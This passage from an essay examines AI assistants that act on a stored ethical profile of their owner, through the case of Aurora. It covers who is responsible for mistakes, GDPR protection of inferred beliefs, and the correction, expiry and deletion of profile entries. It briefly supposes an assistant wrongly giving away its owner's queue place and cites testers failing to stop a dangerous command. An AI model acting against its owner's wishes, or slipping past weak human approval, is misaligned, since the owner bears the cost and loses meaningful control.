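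A human proxy who misjudges a patient's wishes can explain the decision and take the blame for it. When software misjudges its owner's wishes, everyone involved may be able to deny responsibility. If Aurora's assistant wrongly gives away her place in a queue, its maker can say that it followed her profile, Aurora can say that she never held the view it acted on, and the office can say that it received a valid instruction.

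Donati and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that avoiding such gaps in responsibility requires meaningful human control. Approving a profile or an act may not amount to such control, since more than 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to stop a dangerous command, and more than half of the people in the park defended a view opposite to their own. A maker therefore shouldn't escape responsibility just because the owner once pressed "confirm".

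It would be fairer to divide responsibility by the cause of the mistake. Aurora would answer for rules she wrote and the acts they plainly cover. The maker would answer for what its software inferred, and the ticket site for a misleading form. This would require the software to log which rule it used for each act, what evidence the rule came from, and what it showed Aurora if it asked her. A detailed log would help her in a dispute but would also add to an already sensitive file.

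### A file of someone's beliefs

Article 9 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, prohibits processing personal data that reveal a person's political opinions, "religious or philosophical beliefs" or trade union membership, among other things, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The regulation doesn't define philosophical beliefs, and one tick in a carbon box probably doesn't reveal any. But in 2009 a British appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change, with the moral duties that follow from it, could be a philosophical belief under discrimination law. A profile that records many of Aurora's choices and her reasons for them comes much closer to revealing such a belief than a single tick does. Her refusal to take a strike-breaking train might also reveal her political opinions.

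The GDPR has no separate category for inferred data, but its definition of profiling includes predicting a person's preferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. In that Lithuanian case, publishing the name of a person's partner could disclose the person's sexual orientation. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the court added that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. So if software wrongly infers a philosophical belief from Aurora's shopping, that inference probably has the same protection as a belief she really holds.

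Researchers studying ethical profiles have sometimes avoided these rules because they didn't need to know who their participants were. Alfieri and colleagues didn't request informed consent for their 2022 survey, on the grounds that the questionnaire was anonymous. A working profile can't be anonymous to the software that uses it, because the software has to act for a particular person.

Keeping the profile on Aurora's device would reduce the risk considerably. The GDPR doesn't apply to people who process data for purely personal purposes, though it would still apply to a company that stored or analysed the profile for her. But other people can still observe what her software does. When Aurora booked her own tickets, she sometimes forgot the box, so the railway could learn little from her record. If the software applies her rule to all forty bookings, the railway can work it out.

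### Correcting, renewing and deleting a profile

The GDPR gives people the right to correct inaccurate data about themselves and, in many circumstances, to have their data erased. They can also withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. These rights are of little use to a profile's owner unless the profile is designed with some care.

If Aurora cancels a carbon payment that her assistant has made, she may mean "not this time", "not when I travel for work" or "this isn't a moral matter to me". Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents distinguish between rejection of a single action and rejection of a whole approach, and an ethical profile needs the same distinction. Users also need to be able to correct a reason in the profile without changing the act, as with the ad blocker.

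Correcting one entry may leave errors in others that were inferred from it. If the software inferred from Aurora's refusal to fly that she would also avoid hiring a car, changing the entry on flights would not change the one on cars. The software should store where each entry came from and which other entries depend on it. After a correction, it could recalculate the dependent entries or ask her about them.

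Entries also need an expiry date, which the rule for acting or asking can help set. Suppose an entry has a 95% chance of being right today, and 5% of people change their minds about such matters each year. After a year, the chance that it is still right is about 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, which was the threshold for the carbon box. The software should then ask again, because deleting the entry without asking would leave the ticket site's default in place.

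When Aurora withdraws her consent altogether, the software should stop acting immediately and cancel any standing arrangements, such as a monthly donation. It can't undo what it has already done in her name. If her answers helped to estimate the group averages the software uses for other people, deleting her profile may not remove her influence on those averages. She will also have to make choices she hasn't thought about for years, so the software should offer her a plain list of her rules to keep before it deletes them.
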